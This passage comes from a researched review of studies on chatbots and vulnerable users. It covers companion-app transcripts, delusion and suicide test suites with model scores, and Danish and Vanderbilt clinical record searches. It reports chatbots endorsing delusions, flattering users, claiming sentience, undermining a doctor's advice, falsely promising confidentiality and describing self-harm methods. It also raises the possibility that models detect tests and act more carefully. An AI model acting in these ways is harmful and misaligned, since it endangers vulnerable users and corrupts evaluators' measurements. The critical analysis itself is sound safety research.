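The 63.2% doesn't measure how many users are dependent, because many people who use a companion app as intended would show the most common signs. The sign found in the most transcripts was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and the sign found in the most messages was telling it about one's private life. Signs closer to emotional dependence as defined here were rare. Users said they didn't need to talk to other people in five transcripts, and showed compulsive return to the app in one. Transcripts are poor evidence of how common either is, though, because people seldom say that they have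 stopped seeing friends. Of all the messages with signs of overreliance, 61% came from five transcripts, which matches OpenAI's finding that emotional use is concentrated in a small group.

The harm figure also needs care because it includes users who became angry or sad during a conversation, such as a man who told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and got a question about his name in reply. One of the 12 cases centres on a fictional breakup, even though the researchers had removed transcripts that were purely role-play. The researchers found that signs of overreliance often occurred alongside harm, but some of that overlap comes from their definitions, which list "emotional dependence" as a sign of overreliance and "dependency" as a harm.

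Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether open language models could find the 14 signs automatically, and got satisfactory results for 12. In the test sets, one message in five contained the sign. In the real logs, emotional dependence appeared in about one message in 70. If a detector catches 80% of real cases and 80% of its flags on the test set are correct, it must be wrongly flagging 5% of the other messages. In the real logs, only about 19% of its flags would be correct, for the same reason that false alarms could outnumber real cases in OpenAI's weekly rates.

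### How companion apps reply to vulnerable users

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots replied in such conversations. They used 145 donated transcripts and 386 conversations from a study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had an LLM judge sort each user message by type of vulnerability, such as distress or a strongly held belief, and each reply by type, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement. They then estimated how likely each product was to give each type of reply. Their method comes from reinforcement learning, but it gave nearly the same results as counting how often each type of reply followed each type of message.

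When users expressed inner distress, the GPT-4.1 chatbot's rate of giving advice was 25 percentage points higher than Character.AI's and 30 points higher than Replika's. Replika mostly asked questions, while Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, probably because the transcripts covered 112 characters. The products may not explain all of these differences, since people in a weekly study probably bring up different things from people who chose a companion app and then picked which conversations to donate.

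Over the four weeks, the GPT-4.1 chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions. For inner distress, the share of replies that asked questions fell by about eight percentage points a week. The share that set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or pushed back rose by about four points a week, and very little of that increase was pushback. Chu and colleagues interpret these changes as gradual disengagement. But many critics want chatbots to refer distressed people to human help, and the study didn't measure whether users were better or worse off afterwards.

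The evidence that vulnerable users get more accommodating replies is mixed. With GPT-4.1, people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness got fewer questions when they described distressing events. On Replika, people with high scores got more questions about inner distress and less agreement with their beliefs. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because some of the groups were very small. The judge also detected only about a third of the replies that humans had labelled as pushback, boundary-setting or referral, so the chatbots resisted or redirected users more often than the raw figures suggest.

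## Testing chatbots with replayed and simulated conversations

The harmed users' chat logs came mostly from an older ChatGPT model. To find out how a current chatbot responds to someone who is deluded or suicidal, researchers send it messages and score the replies. The same chatbot can look safe in one test and dangerous in another, depending largely on the test's design.

### Four choices in designing a test

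Researchers can test a chatbot with single messages or long conversations. Single messages are easy to repeat and rate, but they can't show whether a chatbot that answers safely at first will go along with harmful requests later. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes how the Seattle company Mpathic tested six leading models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to messages about suicide but did worse when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation.

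The user's messages can be real or simulated. A replay test takes them from a real chat log, so the wording is authentic, but the person can't react to the new model's replies. A fixed script can't adapt to the replies either, and its wording is invented, but every model receives identical messages. If a second language model plays the user, the conversation can develop freely, but each chatbot then gets different messages.

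Researchers also choose whether to test the consumer product or to test the model through its API (application programming interface), which lets software developers send it messages directly. Through the API, a program can run thousands of conversations overnight. Consumers use a website or app, where the company adds a system prompt, safety filters and sometimes memory.

Finally, either people or an LLM judge can score the replies. People are slow and often disagree. An LLM judge is cheap, but a flaw in how it scores one kind of reply will affect every score it gives to replies of that kind.

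### DelusionEval, a replay test

In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues replay the conversations of 18 of the 19 harmed users to newer models. OpenAI and Google, whose models the test covers, both supported the work. The researchers chose the material in four steps:

1. They cut each conversation into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages.
2. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours from their earlier codebook, they looked for the windows in which the original chatbot showed that behaviour most often.
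3. GPT-5.1 rated these windows for how clearly they showed the behaviour and how well a reader could follow them without the earlier messages.
4. Eight researchers read the candidates and kept up to 50 per behaviour.

This produced 589 different conversation histories. To test a model, the researchers give it a history up to the first user message and score its reply. They then discard the reply and give the model the original transcript up to the second user message, and so on. A 20-message history yields about ten replies. The score for a behaviour *a* is

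*S*(*a*) = Σₕ Σᵤ *s*(*a*, *h*, *u*) / Σₕ *U*(*h*)

Here *s* is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the reply to user message *u* of history *h*, and 0 if not. *U*(*h*) is the number of user messages in that history. The score is therefore the share of all replies that show the behaviour. If 8 of 10 replies show it in one history and 1 of 5 in another, the score is 9/15, or 60%, whereas the average of the two rates is 50%. Longer histories count for more, and so do participants who supplied more histories (one supplied 3 and another 99).

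The judge was GPT-5.1, whereas the earlier study used a Gemini model. GPT-5.1's agreement with human labels on these 16 behaviours was slightly lower than Gemini's (kappa of .509 versus .562), so the percentages need the same caution as before.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Implies it is sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
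| GPT-4o (rerun) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

Moore and colleagues combine four of the behaviours into a "delusional" category. The original transcripts scored 86.2% in this category, Grok 4.20 70.0% and GPT-5.4 15.6%. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's score comes from a code for metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the histories chosen for that code. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of replies, so the category score overstates how often it showed the most dangerous behaviour.

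Newer and larger models did not always do better. Among OpenAI's models, the delusional score rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for GPT-4o before falling to 15.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest almost three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely endorsed delusions but also almost never discouraged self-harm, so a model with a low score for harmful behaviour may still fail to help in a crisis. Letting a model reason at length before replying made little difference. A larger Qwen model often justified bad replies in its reasoning text by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing.

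Only six participants supplied the histories for romantic interest, and four supplied those for encouraging violence. But when the researchers left out one participant at a time, none of their main comparisons between models reversed.

### Why GPT-4o did so much better the second time

GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, which is 70.6 points below the original transcripts. But GPT-4o, which wrote at least 64% of the original replies in these histories, scored only 50.3% when Moore and colleagues reran it, so about half of the apparent improvement occurs without a newer model.

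Much of this gap is probably a selection effect, which Moore and colleagues expected because they had picked histories in which the original replies were harmful. Suppose a chatbot gives a delusional reply to half of all messages of a certain kind, at random. A researcher collects 1,000 of its replies and keeps the 500 that were delusional, so the original rate in this set is 100%. If the researcher sends the chatbot the same 500 messages again, only about 250 replies will be delusional, and the chatbot will look twice as safe although it hasn't changed.

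They also suggest that the original products had system prompts, memory or model versions that the rerun lacked. The rerun used a GPT-4o version dated November 2024, which predates the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. If those differences explain much of the gap, replay tests underestimate how often the real products reply badly. That wouldn't follow if the gap arose because histories were selected by their original replies, and the published scores don't show how much each factor contributed. It would be cleaner to select histories by what the user wrote, regardless of the original replies.

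The fairest comparison available is between the two reruns. GPT-5.4 scored 34.7 points lower than GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6), so the improvement is real and large. For discouraging self-harm, selection instead favors the original chatbot, because the researchers picked histories in which it did this. GPT-5.4 still discouraged self-harm far more often.

### What happens when the history gets longer

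In a separate analysis, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversation to the start of each history. With 350 more messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

One possible reason is that chatbots imitate their own earlier replies, and a long history contains more bad ones. Mehta and colleagues had found that a chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies did most to sustain delusional content. Moore and colleagues therefore controlled for how often the behaviour had appeared in earlier replies, and length still seemed to matter. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of relationship behaviours, such as declarations of love, by about six percentage points and of delusional ones by about four. It lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four points and had no clear effect on sycophancy.

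The self-harm figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 30.0% covers all the histories chosen for this behaviour, while the 41.1% covers only those with at least 350 earlier messages. People who talk for that long may write about suicide in ways that are harder to recognise. The researchers repeated the analysis with a constant set of histories for delusional content and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. The formula also counts every user message in a history, so a reply to a message that doesn't mention suicide can count as a failure to discourage it. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the researchers did not release the longer histories, which they could not reliably anonymise.

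DelusionEval also can't measure how a model would have changed the conversation. If a model tells the user in its first reply that there is no secret project, the next history still contains the original chatbot's enthusiastic reply and the user's delighted answer. The score therefore doesn't reflect whether the model would have stopped a spiral early. The test may also put the model in a situation that its own replies would never have led to.

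### Single messages and fixed scripts

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026) tested the actual ChatGPT product with human raters, but only on single messages. Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis, based on a standard clinical interview, and 79 similar messages without them. In August 2025 they sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT, and blinded clinicians rated the 474 replies. When the two main raters differed by one step, the researchers used the milder rating, which favours ChatGPT.

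All three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic messages, though GPT-5 did better than the free version, according to JAMA Network. The 26-fold figure in Dolan's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) probably compares replies to psychotic and ordinary messages rather than replies from different versions, because the three versions had overlapping margins of error. Such a ratio is a poor guide to how common bad replies are, since rates of 26% and 1% have the same ratio as rates of 78% and 3%.

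*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) describes psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripts with 12 user messages each. In each script, a lonely or curious user develops a delusion and then plans something harmful. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half the scripts and disguises them as plausible requests in the other half. Eight models, tested through an API, did significantly worse on the disguised versions. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help.

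Au Yeung and colleagues conclude that models strongly tend to perpetuate delusions rather than challenge them. They scored responses 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for continuing without taking a position, and 2 for agreeing or elaborating. The average was 0.91 and the standard deviation 0.88, which is only possible if about 44% of the scores were 0, 22% were 1 and 35% were 2. The models therefore challenged delusions more often than they endorsed them, though endorsing them about a third of the time is still bad.

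In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models one scripted message a day for 30 days from a stressed, isolated man. His mild odd experiences turn into psychosis, and the AI becomes part of his delusion. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated his experiences as a possible mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies did so from day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant's from day 7 and GPT-4o's from day 22, while four models' replies never did.

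The models that recognised the problem did not all give the same advice. Both GPT-5.1 models came to treat the man as ill but never told him to take a break from the chatbot, while the three Claude 4.5 models each told him to take one on at least 23 of the 30 days. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might produce different dates.

Claude Sonnet 4 performed best of eight models on Psychosis-bench, but it was one of four models that never recognised the illness in the test by Sterna and colleagues. The scoring may explain the difference, because a model that disputes a belief without suggesting that the person is unwell would score well on Psychosis-bench but badly in the other test. The slower script used by Sterna and colleagues may also give fewer obvious warnings. In either case, a model's rank on one test is weak evidence of how it will respond in another situation.

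### Letting a second model play the user

Spiral-Bench, a project by the independent developer Sam Paech, was an early test with a simulated user who responds to the chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who opens with one of 30 messages on subjects such as conspiracies or AI consciousness. After each of 20 exchanges, GPT-5 scores the tested chatbot's reply for nine behaviours, including pushback, sycophancy and reinforcing delusions. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was much less sycophantic.

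*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest simulated conversation, in which a simulated user believes that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers gave five models the same conversation at three lengths, from the opening message to all 116 turns, and scored the replies by hand. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst, 404 Media reports. The safer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the conversation got longer.

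That seems to conflict with DelusionEval, where GPT-5.4 got worse with more history. The invented user in Nicholls and colleagues' test grows steadily and openly stranger, so a longer history contains more warning signs. Real conversations also cover lunch, work and poetry, which may make the warning signs harder to find. But Nicholls and colleagues used only one storyline, so the difference could also be specific to that storyline.

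*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), later published in *Nature Medicine*, covered far more kinds of user. The study combined five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky, to create 30 profiles. An auditor model played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

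Worrying replies were most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk score and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except among Grok models. Some of the harm came from replies that would be kind in another setting, which a test that checks only for dangerous instructions would miss. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who worries about contamination feels better after reassurance, then needs it again, so a chatbot that reassures them every time keeps the illness going.

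Risk also rose over the course of a conversation. The chatbots may have become less cautious, but the auditor may also have pressed harder, since its job was to find failures. According to the University of Oxford, replacing one worrying early reply with a better one made the later exchanges safer. A replay test can't detect this effect. The university also warns that these deliberately difficult conversations can't show how often worrying replies occur in ordinary use.

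Two judge models gave closely matching scores, but they could make the same mistakes. Agreement with clinicians, which the university calls substantial, is better evidence that the scores are accurate. One of the study's lead researchers, Matthew Nour, also works at Microsoft AI. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

### The website and the API give different results

Most of these tests use the API, on the assumption that its model behaves like the one in the product. Kirgis and colleagues checked this assumption with 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages. Research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand and pasted the replies back, while a program ran the same test through the API. In its documentation, OpenAI presented the two API models as equivalent to those on the website.

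GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website than through the API. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, which also did better than GPT-4o through the API. GPT-5 was still sycophantic about once per reply.

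The website test also showed that the total number of referrals can hide differences in their timing. The two models referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mainly near the start, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the simulated user was in more trouble.

Undisclosed updates are another problem. In Spiral-Bench's August 2025 results, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour through the API. Kirgis and colleagues used the same API model name in October and found roughly the reverse. A change to GPT-5 is a more likely cause than a change in the test set-up, because GPT-4o's scores hardly moved over the same two months. Published results should therefore give the test date as well as the model's name, and teams comparing models should test them all in the same week.

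Kirgis and colleagues ran only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access route, and used temporary chats without memory. The two human graders often disagreed, and their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of 0.41. Each human's scores agreed more closely with those from GPT-5, which was also used as a grader, than with the other human's. The main results were the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

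Some safeguards exist only in the product, so testing the underlying model alone can't reveal their faults. For example, the Becker's Behavioral Health article *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's health service in which crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, even when users described specific plans for self-harm.

### Companion apps and invented patients

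*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested companion apps and general assistants through their public interfaces. The team came from a Singapore government agency and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. Its test, MIRROR-Eval, has six simulated users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who think about suicide or have begun to plan it. Google's open model Gemma 3 played the users in 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each. GPT-5.4 then flagged harmful behaviours by the chatbots, such as agreeing that life is hopeless, glorifying suicide or describing methods.

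| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Average flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

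Grok, a general assistant, did about as badly as the companion apps, which fits JCOTS's view that the distinction between general assistants and companion apps is a poor guide to risk. Grok recognised the seriousness of the user's situation in 85.0% of conversations, so noticing a crisis did not prevent harmful replies. The companion apps got worse when the user had a plan. Replika's average rose from 6 flags to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

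The main weakness is the judge, GPT-5.4. Six outside experts approved the definitions of the behaviours but did not check the labels it assigned, so its error rate is unknown. It can also give one reply several flags. Claude scored best, even though an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Only very large errors could explain the gap between 10% and 92.5%, but smaller ones could easily change the order among the companion apps. The three Character.AI characters tested can't represent the whole platform, because users have created tens of millions of them.

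Consumer groups have run smaller tests by hand. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) played a patient on antidepressants in conversations with five of Character.AI's most popular therapist characters. The characters at first discouraged the patient from stopping the medication abruptly, but two later supplied plans for tapering off it, and one of those two told the patient to follow its advice rather than the doctor's. All five claimed that the conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share user data.

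Other testers have posed as teenagers. Experts sent thousands of messages from accounts registered to teenagers for the Common Sense Media test, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. The account type matters because companies may apply stricter settings to minors. Scimex's *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis* describes a study in which companion apps again did worse than general assistants, this time in scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use.

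Like the harmed users' logs, a few conversations conducted by hand can prove that a product gives dangerous advice, but not how often it does so. An advocacy group may also publish the worst of many attempts. To judge such tests, readers need to know how many conversations the testers held, how they chose the characters and whether full transcripts are available.

### Simulated users don't behave like real ones

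In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues ran, GPT-5 persuaded the simulated user to call a crisis line. The user then sent messages about being in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, and GPT-5 kept encouraging them. A real person would have stopped replying. A model instructed to play someone in crisis tends to stay in crisis, so simulations may understate the benefit of a helpful reply. The model may also describe symptoms more clearly than an ill person would, which makes the chatbot's task easier.

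Researchers can partly check how realistic simulated users are by comparing them with donated chat logs. The companion-app users studied by Nguyen and colleagues wrote about 20 words per message, so a simulated user who sends neat paragraphs is a poor match for them. Clinicians could also try to tell simulated users from real ones in unlabeled conversations. Real chat histories avoid invented wording, but those in DelusionEval come from only 18 people.

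### Models may recognise a test

A chatbot may reply more carefully if it detects that a conversation is a test. Even DelusionEval's real conversations contain clues, because the software that removed names replaced them with invented ones, leaving one user looking forward to an "Angela Crane cruise". Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such oddities could reveal the test, but they did not measure whether this changed the replies. Simulated users with textbook symptoms may be even easier to detect.

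This could also distort comparisons between models. If newer models are better at recognising tests, some of their improvement on the tests may not carry over to real users. Researchers could ask each model to sort test conversations from ordinary ones, then check whether the models that sort them best also improve most on the tests. They could also run the same conversation histories once with natural-sounding names and once with odd ones, and compare the replies.

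### Nobody knows what the user would do next

These tests score only text, so raters must decide in advance which replies are good, and that is not always clear. Sterna and colleagues criticise GPT-5.1 for never telling the user to step away from the chatbot, but they also criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating him as ill and withdrawing too early. Someone advised to take a break might call a doctor or open a more agreeable app, and the scores don't measure which of these happens.

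### Which models remain untested

The tests also lag behind the products.

| Test | Who wrote the user's messages | Who scored the replies | Newest OpenAI model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Researchers | Clinicians | GPT-5 |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | A clinician | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Kimi K2 | Two research assistants and GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | An auditor model | LLM judge | GPT-5 |
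| Sterna and colleagues | Researchers | Four psychology students | GPT-5.1 |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Researchers, for an invented user | Researchers | GPT-5.2 |
| Moore and colleagues | 18 harmed users | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Liao and colleagues | Gemma 3 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |

None of them covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The newer models may well be safer, but a later release date is not enough evidence of that, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Testing them would be affordable, since running DelusionEval once on one model cost between $34 and $228 at May 2026 prices, including the judge.

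## Counting cases in clinics and surveys

People who lose touch with reality while using a chatbot often end up in hospital, where a clinician may mention the chatbot in the notes. Researchers can use these notes to count actual illnesses, which they can't do with test conversations. Two research teams, one in Tennessee and one in Denmark, have searched such notes and each found a few dozen cases, but these totals depend heavily on what clinicians ask and write down.

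### The Vanderbilt record search

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The search worked as follows:

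1. The researchers extracted notes from 1 December 2022 to 15 April 2026 on patients in mental health care whose records contained words related to AI.
2. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.
3. Two raters read the notes and discarded accidental matches.
4. The raters sorted the remaining patients into three groups, and a third researcher settled disagreements.

Of 215,712 patients, 73 remained.

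| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) | 27.5 |
| Delusions about AI, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) | 36.5 |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) | 29 |

The first group, which the researchers call "AI psychosis", contains 28 of the 215,712 patients (0.013%, or about one in 7,700). Bergson and colleagues describe this as the prevalence among patients diagnosed with psychosis, but they divided by everyone in mental health care, including people treated for anxiety or insomnia. If, for illustration, 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the prevalence among them would be 0.26%, or 20 times as high.

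The second group shows that AI can easily become part of a patient's delusions without any known chatbot use. Some of these patients may have used a chatbot without telling anybody. If chatbots had made all of them worse, the count would double to 56.

### Why so many were in a first episode

The study's main finding is that 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in either of the other groups. With so few patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. Chatbots provide answers at any hour, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

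That is plausible, but record-keeping could produce the same pattern. Clinicians usually take a fuller history from a patient they have never met, so they are more likely to hear about the chatbot. Patients who have been ill for years have far more notes, which are more likely to include a passing mention of using a chatbot for something like recipes, and that would put them in the neutral group. First-episode patients also tend to be young, and young people use chatbots more, but the published comparison did not adjust for age.

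People having a first psychotic episode may have had other mental illnesses before. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so most were already known to be vulnerable in some way, even if they had never been psychotic.

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with the model's known sycophancy, but say their design can't establish causation. The months after the release make up 57% of the study period, so about 16 cases would fall there if cases were spread evenly. The excess of eight could come from GPT-4o, from growth in chatbot use overall, or from clinicians who started asking about chatbots after reading about "AI psychosis" in the newspapers. ChatGPT is named in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases.

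### Amplifier, object, catalyst and coauthor

The researchers also sorted the 28 cases by the role the chatbot seemed to play, using four types that Flathers, Roux and Torous had proposed earlier in 2026.

| Type | Definition | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | The chatbot worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | AI becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Chatbot use sets off new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
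| Coauthor | User and chatbot develop a harmful story together over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

The types matter because people often take "AI psychosis" to mean that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Only the three catalyst cases, about one patient in 72,000, fit that description. Cases of the object type are weak evidence of harm, as were older delusions about radio and television.

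The absence of coauthors is probably due to the source, since clinicians' notes rarely record who first suggested a delusion. A note might say that the patient talked to ChatGPT for hours and believes he is a prophet, but separating a coauthor from an amplifier requires knowing who first suggested the prophecy. Moore and colleagues found long exchanges of this kind in the logs of harmed users, and Mehta and colleagues found signs of influence in both directions. The distinction between amplifier and catalyst is also unreliable, because it depends on whether anybody noticed earlier symptoms. Two raters agreed on the type 83.3% of the time. If both used the types about as often as the final results suggest, they would agree 47% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly .68. That is respectable, but it measures only how consistently the two raters read the same brief notes.

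### The Danish record search

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had already run a similar search in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million people. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how the team searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and agreed on 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences.

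Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, including some in which patients used a chatbot to fixate on calories. The Vanderbilt search would have missed most of these other harms because it included only patients with a psychotic disorder.

The Danish notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Apparently useful or harmless use therefore appears in the notes at least about as often as harmful use. These counts don't show whether chatbots do more good than harm to psychiatric patients, because a psychotic episode can outweigh many useful explanations of a diagnosis.

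The 11 patients with delusions make up 0.020% of the Danish total, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt. With counts this small, chance could easily explain the difference. The studies also differ in ways that should push the rates apart. The Danish search ended ten months earlier and used a narrow list of words, but it did not require a diagnosis of psychosis, and its patients were in specialist psychiatric care. The rough agreement between the two rates is therefore weaker support for either one than it looks.

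Østergaard's public statements have been stronger than these numbers alone would justify. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard argues that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The same announcement stresses that the study does not document a causal relationship. Caution seems sensible for patients even on weak evidence, because they lose little by avoiding long late-night sessions with a chatbot. But concluding scientifically that chatbots are risky for these patients would require a comparison group, which the study lacks.

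### Does 0.013% match OpenAI's figure?

The 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues report measures something different from OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's.

| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the total | Patients in mental health care | Patients in psychiatric care | ChatGPT users active in a week |
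| Period | 40 months | 33 months | One week |
| What makes a case | A psychotic disorder and a note that chatbot use made it worse | A note suggesting that chatbot use may have done harm | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Must the chatbot have contributed? | Yes, in the raters' judgement | Possibly | No |
| Share | 0.013% | 0.07% (delusions 0.02%) | 0.07% |

OpenAI's 0.01% is the closest of its figures to Vanderbilt's, but it is a share of messages, not people. OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania is more than five times as high as Vanderbilt's figure. The Danish study's 38 of 54,000 patients also comes to 0.07%, but this does not confirm OpenAI's estimate, because the 38 include people with eating disorders and compulsions.

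We can compare the two figures by applying OpenAI's rate of 0.07% to Vanderbilt's patients. If a third of the 215,712 patients used ChatGPT in a given week, about 50 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania that week. The record search found 28 cases in about 176 weeks. We would also expect psychiatric patients to show such signs more often than the average user, which makes the gap wider.

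The gap has several possible explanations. Many of the users OpenAI counts may be false alarms. Others may be ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and Vanderbilt's raters would not have counted them. Vanderbilt's clinicians may also have missed most of the cases they should have recorded. Neither source contains the information needed to estimate how much each of these contributes, so neither can validate the other.

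OpenAI's figures also change as people repeat them. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) gives the 0.07% as a monthly rate. A journal review applies the 0.15%, which OpenAI reported for suicidal planning or intent, to severe distress "including suicidal ideation and delusion". OpenAI's own wording is therefore a safer source for these rates.

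### How much the notes miss

Cases go uncounted when the patient never reaches the clinic, when nobody learns about the chatbot and records it, or when the search terms don't match the note. According to Petrova, the Danish clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients who consult chatbots alongside their doctors, notes that some admit using a chatbot but hide what they told it. A search for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" misses a note that mentions only Replika or "an AI girlfriend".

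The Danish figures give a sense of how much chatbot use goes unrecorded. If only a tenth of the 54,000 patients had ever used a chatbot, which is a low guess, that would be 5,400 people. The notes mention chatbots for 126 patients, or 2.3% of that number.

It would be wrong to conclude that the true number of harmed patients is therefore 40 times as high. A patient who thinks ChatGPT has revealed a conspiracy will probably mention it, while a patient who uses it for recipes probably won't. If *r* is the share of harmful cases that end up in the notes and in the search results, then

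true cases = recorded cases / *r*

For Vanderbilt's 28 patients, the result depends almost entirely on a number nobody has measured.

| Share of harmful cases recorded (*r*) | True cases | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 | 0.013% |
| 50% | 56 | 0.026% |
| 10% | 280 | 0.13% |
| 2% | 1,400 | 0.65% |

Under-recording makes the count too low, so 0.013% is best read as a minimum for cases in which clinicians saw a link. The figure for cases that chatbots caused could be lower, because clinicians and raters may blame the chatbot for an illness that would have come anyway. Vanderbilt's clinicians decided to count cases after noticing a rise, so a hospital chosen at random might have found fewer.

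Uneven recording distorts rates and trends as well as totals. Of the 45 Vanderbilt patients with documented chatbot use, 28 (62%) got worse in connection with it, but that percentage is not the risk to a psychotic patient who uses ChatGPT, because much uneventful use goes unrecorded. The Danish team found a growing number of notes over time, but according to Aarhus University, Østergaard thinks part of the rise probably comes from greater awareness among staff. Østergaard still thinks the recorded cases are "the tip of the iceberg".

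### What a single case can show

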